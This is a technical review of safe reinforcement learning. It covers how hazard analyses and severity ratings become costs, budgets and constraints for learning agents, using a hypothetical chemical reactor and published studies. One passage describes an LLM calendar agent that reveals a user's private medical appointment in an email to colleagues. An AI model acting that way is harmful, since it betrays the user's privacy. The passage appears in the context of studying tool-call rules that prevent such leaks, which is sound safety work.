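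*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies a risk norm to collisions with pedestrians. It sets a minimum average time between accidents for each range of impact speeds, then divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by that figure. For example, if the car meets a pedestrian every 10 hours and may hit one no more than once every 10 million hours, it can hit at most one in a million of those it meets. LOPA uses the same division to find how reliable a trip must be. The paper assumes fixed encounter rates for urban and highway driving, so it relies partly on given exposure, which Warg and colleagues wanted to avoid.

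Kushwaha and colleagues explain that with several budgets, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random to meet the limits exactly. One limit can be enough to cause this. Suppose the reactor can run only at 460 K, with 0.0001 ruptures a year, or at 475 K, with 0.005, and the limit is 0.001. The agent would earn the most by running at 475 K about 18% of the time. A plant manager may reasonably prefer to give up the extra output and always run at 460 K.

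### Putting harms in order of priority

Another way to avoid prices is to rank the harms and deal with them in order. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn only from recorded data. Training first reduces the most important cost below a threshold. It then reduces the next cost, considering only policies that keep the first below its threshold, and so on. Finally, it maximizes reward among the policies that keep every cost below its threshold.

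The thresholds make this method similar to setting separate budgets. If some policy can meet every threshold, the same policies remain at the end whatever the order, and they are exactly those that a CMDP with several budgets would allow. The order affects how training proceeds, but it affects the result only when the thresholds conflict or training fails to find a good policy. The reward phase even uses a multiplier λ for each cost, so that the agent keeps what it learned earlier.

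Yang and colleagues first tested a version with a single cost on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 250 test runs per task. It stayed within budget on all 12. So did two earlier methods, LSPC-O and FISOR. The table gives averages over each group of tasks, with reward on a standard scale and cost as a share of the budget:

| Method | Reward, first 5 tasks | Cost, first 5 tasks | Reward, other 7 tasks | Cost, other 7 tasks |
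|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe earned modestly more reward than LSPC-O, the most of any method, but incurred two to four times as much cost. Yang and colleagues treat all costs below the budget as equally safe. This is consistent with a threshold, but most people wouldn't expect it from a method that puts safety first.

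A second experiment, in a driving simulator, had one cost for crashes and another for speeding. With either cost ranked first, the agent reduced that cost, then the other, and then increased its reward while keeping both costs within their limits.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained agents on a weighted sum of penalties, with a weight of 1 for speeding and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 for crashes. None of these weights produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight on crashes didn't reliably reduce crashes. This is reasonable evidence against guessing a fixed weight, but it is little help in judging separate budgets with adjustable multipliers, because the driving experiment didn't test them.

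Learning from recorded data is a particular problem for the reactor because the plant's records contain no ruptures. The highest-priority cost would be zero for every recorded action, so the first phase of training would teach the agent nothing. A precursor cost could replace the rupture cost. The data required by the paper's guarantees also grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to account for slower hazards would require 10,000 times as much data.

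The main objection to strict priority, which Weng raised against lexicographic rules, is that it can allow any loss on a lower-priority concern for a negligible gain on a higher-priority one. A threshold prevents this once the higher-priority concern is within its limit.

The problem returns if the thresholds conflict. Suppose one policy causes 0.000101 ruptures a year and no tank fires, while another causes 0.0001 ruptures and one tank fire a year. If the limit for ruptures is 0.0001 and no other policy is available, strict priority selects the second. The plant then loses $3.2 million a year in fires to save $32 a year in expected rupture losses. An engineer would ask for a slightly higher rupture limit, but the algorithm applies the limit it is given, so the designer should check how a small change in each threshold would affect the other harms.

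### Average years and the worst ones

Even for a plant with only one kind of harm, an assessment has to add up possible outcomes, and a limit on expected cost ignores how those outcomes are spread. At the register's frequencies, a policy that causes only gas vents and one that causes only ruptures would each result in average losses of $1,000 a year.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Kushwaha and colleagues list among the alternatives to a plain expected cost, is the average over the worst outcomes only. For a total cost *C* and a level α, such as 0.99 for the worst 1%, it is

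$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - z)\big]}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

The best *z* is a loss at the edge of the worst cases, and the second term adds the average amount by which those cases exceed it. Assuming at most one event a year, the two policies compare as follows:

| Years included in the average | Vents only | Ruptures only |
|---|---|---|
| All years | $1,000 | $1,000 |
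| Worst 1% | $3,200 | $100,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | $3,200 | $1M |
| Worst 0.001% | $3,200 | $32M |

A limit of $10,000 on the average of the worst 1% of years would allow the first policy and rule out the second. But the company has to choose the percentage carefully. Only about one in 300 of those worst years contains a rupture, so the $100,000 figure is still mostly an average of quiet years.

CVaR also works better than a limit on the probability of a large loss when a plant's limit is split among its units. Suppose two units each have a 0.6% chance a year of losing $10 million, independently of each other. Each unit meets a 1% limit, but the plant fails it because the chance that at least one unit has a loss is about 1.2%. The CVaR for the worst 1% of years is $6 million for each unit and about $10 million for the plant. The CVaR of the whole can never exceed the sum of the CVaRs of its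 parts, so limits on the parts guarantee a limit on the whole.

CVaR is hard to estimate for rare events. In 1,000 simulated years of the policy that causes only ruptures, there is a 97% chance that no rupture happens, which makes the estimate zero. Precursor costs solve this problem for an expected cost but not for CVaR. An agent that pays $0.006 a minute at 460 K pays about $3,200 every year, so its worst year looks the same as its average one. To limit the worst years, the designer needs a simulator that produces actual ruptures, perhaps by making pump failures artificially common and correcting for that in the calculation.

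Some limits apply to what actually happens rather than to an average. A permit might allow four gas vents a year. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou handle hard limits, such as a maintenance budget, by adding a running total to the state description, so the agent can see how much of its allowance remains and act accordingly. This works for things the agent can stop doing, such as opening a vent valve when a safe alternative exists, but a running total can't guarantee that a pump won't fail.

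### Who bears the harm

A total also doesn't show who is at risk. Suppose 20 people work near the reactor by day and two by night, always the same two, and that a rupture would kill each person present with a probability of one half. Ruptures happen only when the reactor runs hot, at a rate of 0.0001 a year, and half of the hot running is at night. If the agent moves all the hot running to the night shift, expected deaths fall from 0.00055 to 0.0001 a year. The agent's cost falls by more than 80%, but the risk to each of the two night workers doubles.

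Safety regulators have long checked both figures. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive has since withdrawn, covered sites with major accident hazards. It measured the risk to society as a whole by the expected number of deaths, after research had questioned the practice of giving extra weight to large accidents. Even if that number was low, inspectors had to be satisfied that no individual or group faced a relatively high risk that the operator could reasonably reduce. Primatech similarly recommends separate risk matrices for individuals and for groups.

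The British guidance also made the amount operators had to spend on safety depend on the risk. It valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and operators had to pay for a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance mentioned a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit, or £16.5 million per death prevented, with higher multiples where the initial risk was higher. Inspectors could also ask for more if there was a hospital nearby, or many children or elderly people, because these groups are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable.

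A designer can copy either idea. Giving more weight to harm to people who already face a high risk would make the agent less likely to schedule all the hot running on the night shift. A separate cost function and budget for each group would set a firm limit, provided the simulator records who is on site when the vessel bursts.

Warg and colleagues raise the same problem for cars. If collisions with children were harder to avoid than collisions with adults, a company could meet its limit on fatalities with a design whose only victims were children. They say this would hardly be acceptable, even if the total were low compared with deaths caused by human drivers. A separate limit for children would rule this out, but to meet that limit, the car's sensors would have to distinguish children from adults reliably enough.

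## Published routes from hazard analysis to training signal

Researchers have connected hazard analysis to learning agents in several ways, including test procedures, software tools and reward functions. In most of this work, they use the analysis to decide which events count as harmful. The numbers assigned to those events usually come from elsewhere, such as an earlier paper, trial and error, or a severity level copied straight into the code.

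### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

Several of these projects use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. An STPA team starts from the commands that people and machines give and asks when each one would be dangerous, whereas a HAZOP team starts from deviations such as "no coolant flow". In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that safety is a control problem, because losses can occur even when every component works as designed.

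The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked vessel, and the hazards that can lead to them, such as a reactor above 480 K. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Next, it looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands (or missing commands) that would lead to a hazard in some situation. There are four kinds:

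| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The agent leaves the coolant flow unchanged as the temperature nears 480 K |
| The controller gives it | The agent increases the feed while the coolant pump is stopped |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent cuts the feed only after the reaction has started to run away |
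| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent restores the feed before the reactor has cooled |

The team also writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act this way. For example, the agent might cut the feed late because its temperature readings are delayed, or because its simulator never included a pump stop. Each unsafe control action leads to a constraint, such as "the agent must cut the feed within 30 seconds of a pump stop". A designer can turn this constraint into an indicator cost of 1 per breach, but STPA doesn't supply a dollar value or a budget.

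Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a catalyst change. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had found no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two substances did react, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. An agent trained in a simulator built on the same belief would have learned that heating the reactor was harmless.

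There is some evidence that STPA finds flaws that HAZOP misses. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant, where a HAZOP had produced 436 recommended actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team found the flaw without knowing about the fire, using fewer than half the people and less than half the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant where the HAZOP had already missed the flaw, so the comparison could not have favoured HAZOP on that flaw.

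### Whether to estimate likelihood

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, instead of by probability and severity, and STPA does not estimate how often events will happen. She argues more fully against likelihood estimates in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019). Past frequencies describe old designs, and companies usually build a new system because the old one is no longer good enough. Even when a design stays the same, people start to use it differently. Teams also tend to leave out causes they can't count, such as confused operators or wrong software requirements, which makes an event look less likely than it is.

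One of Leveson's examples is an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was duplicated and the software had been developed rigorously. Neither measure protects against errors in the software's requirements. Using STPA, her group found realistic ways that every failure the assessment had called improbable could happen. She also describes a naval vessel that collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service, apparently in a way that an STPA study had identified and the project had ignored.

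Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from people who work on the method. The ammonia study, which she also cites, is stronger support because its teams disagreed widely about frequencies.

Defenders of quantitative risk assessment reply that money is limited, so someone has to compare hazards anyway. Suppose the plant runs its reactor at 475 K and can afford only one of two improvements, which cost the same. A second, independent trip that fails one time in 100 would save about $158,000 a year in expected rupture losses. A better level alarm that halves tank fires would save about $500 a year. A list of constraints gives no reason to prefer either, but the estimates favour the trip even if they are poor. If the estimated rupture frequency were 33 times too high, which was the spread for a pressurised tank in the ammonia study, the trip would still save about $4,800 a year.

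This reply is convincing for hazards the team has identified, but it does not help with a case like Moerdijk, where people would have estimated the frequency of the reaction as zero.

Leveson also compares controls, suggesting a ranking from 1 to 4, where 1 means that the design eliminates the cause and 4 means that the only protection is training and procedures. For a NASA study of hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, her group used weighted averages to combine severity with scores for how well each hazard could be mitigated. These ratings are also ordinal. The reactor's trip would rank 3, the level for detecting and mitigating a problem, whether it failed one time in 10 or one in 1,000, although ruptures would be 100 times as frequent in the first case.

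The designer can set the cost of a rupture without estimating its likelihood, but the simulator still needs a rate for pump stops, and Leveson's criticism applies to that rate. Constraints on the agent's own commands avoid this problem, because a budget of zero for failing to cut the feed within 30 seconds doesn't depend on how often pumps stop.

### A hazard analysis of a trained drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA for agents whose neural networks turn sensor readings directly into commands, so nobody can examine the steps in between. They divide the agent's task into phases, test the trained agent under disturbances in each phase, and use the failures to revise its training.

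The example is a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver the package within 0.5 metres of its target. The analysis lists four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. The three hazards are flying too close to an obstacle, not reaching the destination, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre.

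The agent trained for 20 million steps. Senczyszyn and colleagues based its reward function on two earlier papers about landing drones, not on the four losses. They then tested how well it flew around a tree, with 20 flights at each wind speed:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights out of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 20 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 19 | 95% |
| 9 | 11 | 55% |
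| 18 | 8 | 40% |

The paper concludes that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resemble those in training. Twenty flights are too few to support this, because an agent that failed one flight in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding on at least 19 of 20. The overall decline as the wind rises is clear, although the last two rows differ by only three flights.

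To score how closely the drone passed the tree, the paper uses

$$\text{Penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

where $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum separation and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the distance that the drone's laser sensor measures. With a minimum of 0.25 metres, the penalty is 0 at that distance, −2.5 at half of it and −5 on contact. Presumably it applies only inside the minimum, because the formula would otherwise give a bonus of 5 at half a metre.

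The penalty depends only on distance. A drone that passes close to a tree at 1.5 metres per second gets the same penalty as one that passes at 15, although the faster one has 100 times the kinetic energy. The penalty is also the same for passing a person as for passing a tree. The paper does not derive the 5 from the four losses, so there is no way to tell how many close passes should equal one injury or one lost package.

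The success rate has a different problem, since it can be 100% even when a hazard occurs. With a single tree and no wind, the drone broke the minimum separation, which is the first hazard on the list, but all 20 flights counted as successes because none ended in a loss. The group's slides from the year before, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), report that the baseline flights kept the minimum separation, which conflicts with the paper.

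After the tests, Senczyszyn and colleagues planned two changes to training. They added stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a reward penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves out the results for lack of space, but the slides report that the success rate rose from 55% to 95% after the team added wind to training. If they again used 20 flights per condition, that is a rise from 11 successes to 19, which is unlikely to be luck.

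This result is good evidence that training in wind helps, but it doesn't show whether the new penalty does. The slides list an improved reward function as a separate measure and give no figure for its effect. If the retrained agent also had the new penalty, the 95% figure reflects both changes. The group could measure each effect by training four agents, one with both wind and the penalty, one with each alone, and one with neither, and counting breaches of the minimum separation as well as successful flights.

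### A learner that searches for loss scenarios

A similarly named project, *STPA-RL* (2024), uses reinforcement learning to do part of the hazard analysis. Chang, Kwon and Kwon trained an agent to operate the doors between a railway platform and the track, then recorded the sequences of events in which it reached a hazard. Analysts normally work out these loss scenarios by hand.

In the simulation, the door has four positions, the train is stopped, ready or moving, and an obstacle is either present or absent. The agent can open or close the door, which gives only 48 combinations of state and action. The four hazards are the door opening while the train is moving, closing on a person or object, staying shut after the train stops, and staying open when the train is about to leave.

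The agent earns 1 for each safe action, whichever hazard that action avoids. Keeping the door shut while the train is moving, when opening it could kill someone, earns the same as opening it for passengers who would otherwise miss their stop. Half of the 48 combinations count as safe. The published rule includes among them opening the door whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving, so the agent is rewarded for violating the analysis's first safety constraint.

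The most common hazard in testing was the door staying open before departure, which accounted for 38% of hazard occurrences. Chang and colleagues propose using such frequencies to set priorities. However, this figure comes from a simulator in which the agent chose actions partly at random, so it is weak evidence of how often the hazard would occur at a station, and it doesn't measure severity. The recorded sequences are more useful because an engineer can check whether a real door could follow them.

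### From a hazard list to a controller

*YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a software tool that covers almost the whole route from hazard list to controller. Its example is a factory cell where an operator works beside a robot arm and a welder. The engineer enters hazards from a HAZOP or similar study, such as "human close to active welder", and adds probabilities for human errors and faulty sensors. In the example, the operator enters the cell 20% of the times when entry is forbidden, and a range sensor misses 5% of entries. The engineer also lists possible responses, such as slowing or stopping the robot.

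The tool turns this into a Markov decision process. A separate program, PRISM, then searches for the most productive policy that keeps total risk below a limit the user chooses. This is the same kind of problem as a CMDP, but PRISM calculates the answer from the probabilities instead of learning by trial and error, so it can account for an event that happens once in a billion steps without the event having to occur first. However, an engineer has to write out every state and probability, which is practical only for fairly small models.

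The tool takes its risk numbers directly from the severity levels. In the example, an injury near the welder has severity class 5, which the tool converts into a cost of 5.0. Gleirscher says that class 5 could, for instance, mean "high". The ratio between two such costs is therefore as arbitrary as the ratio between a gas vent at severity level 1 and a rupture at level 5.

The tool also assigns this cost at the wrong time. An operator who leaves the cell while the welder is active has a 5% chance of injury, but the model assigns a cost of 5.0 to every such exit, whether or not an injury occurs. A hundred exits cost 500, although the five expected injuries should cost 25. If another hazard had the same severity but a 1% chance of injury, its cost would be 100 times too high instead of 20 times, so the error also distorts the hazards' relative costs. Gleirscher acknowledges the problem and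 explains that the obvious solution, adding a state for each outcome, would double the model's size each time. A simpler remedy is to assign a precursor cost instead, severity multiplied by probability, which gives 0.25 per exit and needs no extra states.

YAP also lets engineers enter only the change in risk between two activities, because they often don't know the absolute level. In the example, switching from welding to exchanging a workpiece lowers the risk by 2. The published values all fit a single scale, on which the cell scores 0 when off, 1 when idle, 3 when exchanging workpieces and 5 when welding. Differences may be easier to judge, but the result still depends on the steps of this scale being equal.

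*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) describes an earlier scheme for automated vehicles that keeps severities as words. Its "risk structures" map how hazards arise, how a vehicle can mitigate them and which mishaps can follow. Each mishap is rated marginal, critical or fatal, and a defined operator combines that rating with the probability of reaching the mishap. This avoids invalid arithmetic on severities, but the operator has to serve as a risk matrix. The formula uses the severity of the mildest mishap that can follow from a state, so at the reactor, a state that could lead to either a gas vent or a rupture would get the vent's severity.

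### A driving reward based on stopping distances

Some researchers derive part of the training signal from physics instead of from severity levels. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent a failure that Knox and colleagues had identified, in which a car earns more reward by crashing than by waiting. Their reward function includes a penalty that grows as the car gets too close to another vehicle or an obstacle.

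For the car, the distance that counts as too close depends partly on speed. For a stationary obstacle, the desired clearance is the distance the car would cover if it accelerated as hard as possible for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With the paper's values, that is about 4 metres at 3 m/s and 9.7 metres at 6 m/s. The drone's minimum separation was 0.25 metres at any speed.

The remaining numbers are less well supported. At each step, the risk penalty is at most 1 and progress at full speed earns 1, so progress can fully offset the highest risk. The rewards for how a drive ends share a weight of 50, which the paper describes as empirically tuned. The penalty is 25 to 50 for a collision, depending on speed, and 50 for leaving the road, while a well-placed arrival earns 50. Ignoring the rewards along the way, an agent that could end the drive with a reward of zero would gain by attempting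 any crossing with a better than even chance of success, even if every failure were a collision at full speed.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward in simulated junctions without traffic lights, at three traffic densities. The table compares it with a version that has every term except the risk penalty:

| Outcome | Density 0.5, without → with | Density 0.75, without → with | Density 1.0, without → with |
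|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 64.0% → 73.1% | 45.5% → 60.6% | 36.3% → 48.4% |
| Collision | 35.5% → 19.6% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 62.7% → 38.8% |
| Left the road | 0.2% → 7.3% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0.0% → 12.8% |

The penalty reduced collisions. The paper reports an average decrease of 21%, which matches the average drop in percentage points. Relative to the original rates, the decrease is about 42%. But the car left the road far more often, which the paper calls a necessary trade-off. Collisions and road departures combined fell by about 11 or 12 percentage points on average, roughly half the drop in collisions alone.

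The value of this trade depends on what the car hits when it leaves the road. The reward function scores every such exit the same as a full-speed collision, whether the car ends up in an empty field or on a crowded pavement. A hazard analysis could have supplied separate severities for the two. Even with the penalty, the car collided in 39% of drives in the densest traffic, so none of these agents is close to a tolerable collision rate.

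### Rules without costs

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose using STPA without a numerical cost. They consider agents built on large language models that can use tools such as email. In their example, an agent manages the calendar of a user whose appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

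The developer first lists the people affected and what they value, then treats the opposite of each value as a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The developer uses these losses to derive rules on which tools the agent may use and what data may pass between them. Some rules block an action, such as sending private details to people who weren't invited to an appointment. Others require an action, allow it automatically or allow it only if the user confirms. A separate program checks every tool call before it runs, so safety doesn't depend on what the language model has learned.

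Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, where software searched all sequences of actions up to a limited length. Without the rules, the software quickly found private data leaking into an email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still create events, reschedule them and notify people. This guarantee holds within the model but depends on correct labels, because the rule doesn't apply to a private appointment that nobody has marked as private.

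This approach suits tool calls because a program can stop each one before it has any effect. A program could also reject any reactor setpoint above 475 K, but it could not block a pump failure. Developers still have to decide which losses are important enough to address. Doshi and colleagues say that developers can adjust the rules to the severity and likelihood of the risks they will accept.

Language models can also draft the hazard analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that does this, using models from five companies, and it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If a designer assigned a separate cost to each action, the total cost for the same behaviour could depend on which model wrote the analysis, so the list is better used to design tests and constraints.

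### Justifying the numbers in a safety case

Companies that operate dangerous systems often have to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sketches one for a system that keeps learning while in use. The main claim rests on four others: the system's current configuration is safe, it can change its behaviour safely, it has a fail-safe state, and it can reach that state safely.

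They name the choice of cost and reward as an open challenge and don't offer a method for choosing the numbers. A system with overly protective settings may bring little benefit, while overly liberal ones may raise the risk significantly. They also ask what a system should do when a change would increase safety but reduce privacy, and when it should consult the people affected.

The reactor's figures show what such a method would have to document. The $32 million for a rupture requires an estimate of the loss, the 0.01 for the trip requires test records, and the budget requires a tolerable frequency that management has approved. A reviewer can challenge each of these separately. A reviewer has much less to examine in the drone's 5 and the car's 50, because neither paper connects its number to a loss.

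### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent on differently scaled versions of one hazard register, so the case against using severity levels as costs rests on arithmetic and on related experiments.

Most of those experiments multiply all costs or all rewards by the same factor. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Achiam, Held and colleagues, describes training a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. The robot maximised its reward but broke its constraint heavily with a penalty of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5. *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks in which agents learn from images, tested cost scales of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and also found the balance between reward and cost highly sensitive to the scale.

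With an adjustable multiplier, rescaling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can still affect training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports tests with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning differed at each scale until the method also adjusted for the relative size of reward and cost. Neither point shows what happens when a designer changes the value of a rupture relative to a vent, since λ multiplies both by the same amount.

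In the closest experiment, a driving test, Yang and colleagues varied the penalty for crashes relative to the penalty for speeding. This did change the relative weight of harms, but the test covered only two, and their weights were fixed penalties that did not come from a hazard register.

A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could train agents on one simulated plant and one register, using costs of 1 to 5, costs of 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps, and dollar midpoints. Each budget would equal the total that the plant's current operation incurs under that numbering. They would then count the vents, fires and ruptures each agent causes and compare the losses in dollars. They would have to make ruptures artificially common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards, because otherwise the rupture counts would all be zero.

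The plant must also let the agent trade one harm for another. For example, it could have a vent valve that the agent can open early, which leads to more vents but fewer ruptures. If running the plant cooler reduced every harm in the same proportion, all three sets of costs would favour the same policies, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the scale doesn't matter.

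## Learning the cost from human judgements

A designer can ask people to judge examples of the agent's behaviour and fit a cost function to their answers. This avoids having to set a penalty by hand for each event, such as a crash or a close pass. But the answers people give most easily, such as "unsafe" or "this one is worse", contain little information about how much worse one event is than another.

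### Safe or unsafe

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use the simplest kind of human judgement, a label of safe or unsafe. An evaluator watches a whole run, then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. Their method, RLSF, uses these labels to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for each combination of state and action. It does not learn the budget, which the designer has to know already.

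Chirra and colleagues chose two cost values because people find them easier to assign, and they cite earlier evidence that people are less consistent when asked for numbers. That is a good reason, but any yes-or-no cost assigns 1 to both a gas vent and a vessel rupture. If the budget is the invented register's total of about 0.32 events a year, an agent that stopped venting could burst the vessel about once every three years and stay within budget.

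The labels also don't show which moment in a segment was unsafe. RLSF gives every moment the label of its segment, then estimates how safe a state is from the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments:

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

A state costs 1 if this share is below one half. Suppose the reactor spends 1,000 minutes at 475 K in segments marked safe and 1,500 minutes in segments that end in overheating. The share is 40%, so 475 K gets a cost of 1 although no evaluator objected to it. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough correct labels, this kind of mistake can only overstate the cost, so a policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. The mistake might even be useful at the reactor as a crude precursor cost.

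(Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, learn constraints from recordings of experts instead of labels, and also end up with a cost of 1 or 0.)

### Which of two is worse

Comparisons seem to offer more, because a person who can't put a number on a rupture can still say that it is worse than a vent. To turn such answers into costs, most researchers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person calls A worse than B as

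$$P(A \text{ worse than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C_B - C_A}}$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two costs. Equal costs give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the answers as well as possible.

Only the difference between the two costs appears in the formula, so adding the same amount to every cost changes nothing, and the comparisons alone can't say which event has a cost of zero. The size of a difference comes entirely from how often people disagree. To get from disagreement to a number, the model has to assume a particular pattern of random error. The table shows what happens if the errors follow a normal distribution instead, scaled so that both versions agree at 73%:

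| Share who call A worse | Cost difference, Bradley-Terry | Cost difference, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6.0 |

The two versions nearly agree while opinion is divided and drift apart as it becomes unanimous. Disasters are at the unanimous end.

Suppose 100 engineers compare events from the register. They vote 73 to 27 that a small relief release is worse than a gas vent, so the model puts the release 1 unit above the vent. All 100 say that a vessel rupture is worse than a vent. That result is unlikely unless the true share is above about 97%, which means a difference of at least 3.5 units, but it sets no upper limit. The fit keeps improving as the difference grows, so the fitted difference depends on when training stops, or on any term in the code that discourages large values.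 In dollars, the gap between the rupture and the vent is about 1,100 times the gap between the release and the vent, but the votes can't show whether that ratio is 3.5 or 1,100.

A less obvious problem arises if people misjudge losses by a factor (two or three times too high, say) rather than by a fixed amount. Suppose 90% of people recognise a tenfold larger loss as worse, anywhere on the scale. With the vent set to 0, the fitted model assigns 2.2 to the release, 6.6 to the tank fire and 8.8 to the rupture. These values are the severity levels minus one, multiplied by 2.2. An agent that adds them up will make the same bad trade-offs as one trained on the severity levels.

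### Costs with a long tail

Li and colleagues identify a related fault in the standard model when it supplies the cost for a constrained agent. The true costs of different runs usually have a long upper tail, because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle tends to stay in trouble for a while. The standard model learns the order of the runs but tends to spread their costs symmetrically. This shortens the tail and lowers its estimate of the average cost, which is the quantity the budget limits.

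For example, suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth costs 200. The average is 29, which is over a budget of 20. A learned cost that treats zero as the limit might give the nine runs −1 each and the tenth +5. These scores rank the runs correctly and put each one on the correct side of zero, but they average −0.4, so the agent appears to be within budget. The tenth run would need a score above 9 to bring the average above zero.

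Their evaluator gives a safe or unsafe label to each run as well as comparing runs. Li and colleagues treat the label as one more comparison, against an imaginary run that exactly uses up the budget and has a learned cost of zero. This fixes the zero that comparisons leave open, and it means the designer doesn't have to know the budget. For an unsafe run with learned cost *C*, the standard training loss and their replacement are

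$$-\log \sigma(C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log \sigma(C - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The constant δ creates a "dead zone" just above zero. Unsafe runs now have to score well above δ, instead of just above zero, before the loss becomes small, which stretches the upper tail. A second new term lowers the loss when the cost model's scores are more spread out, which gives the agent a clearer signal.

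They compared four methods on simulated robot tasks. The first, an oracle, was PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. The table gives the true average cost of the finished agents, with reward in brackets:

| Task and budget | Oracle | Dead zone | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push a box, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
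| Press buttons, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

Agents trained with the standard model went 20% to 35% over budget on these tasks, although their learned cost was close to the limit. Adding the dead zone kept agents under budget, but they earned about a third less reward than the oracle on the pushing task and slightly less on the other two. RLSF overestimated the cost, as its theory predicts, and its agents became too cautious to do much. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its performance worsens with long segments. In their own tests, Chirra and colleagues report RLSF results close to those obtained with a known cost.

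On the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model, 82% against 80%, but its agent exceeded the budget by more than a quarter. A designer therefore has to check a cost model's averages as well as how accurately it predicts people's judgements.

In these robot tests, a program, not people, produced the labels from the true cost, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes error-free feedback. Error-free labels probably make the standard model look worse than it would with human raters. Bradley-Terry infers the size of a difference from disagreement among labels, and a program that always picks the lower-cost run produces no disagreement, whether the difference is 1 or 50.

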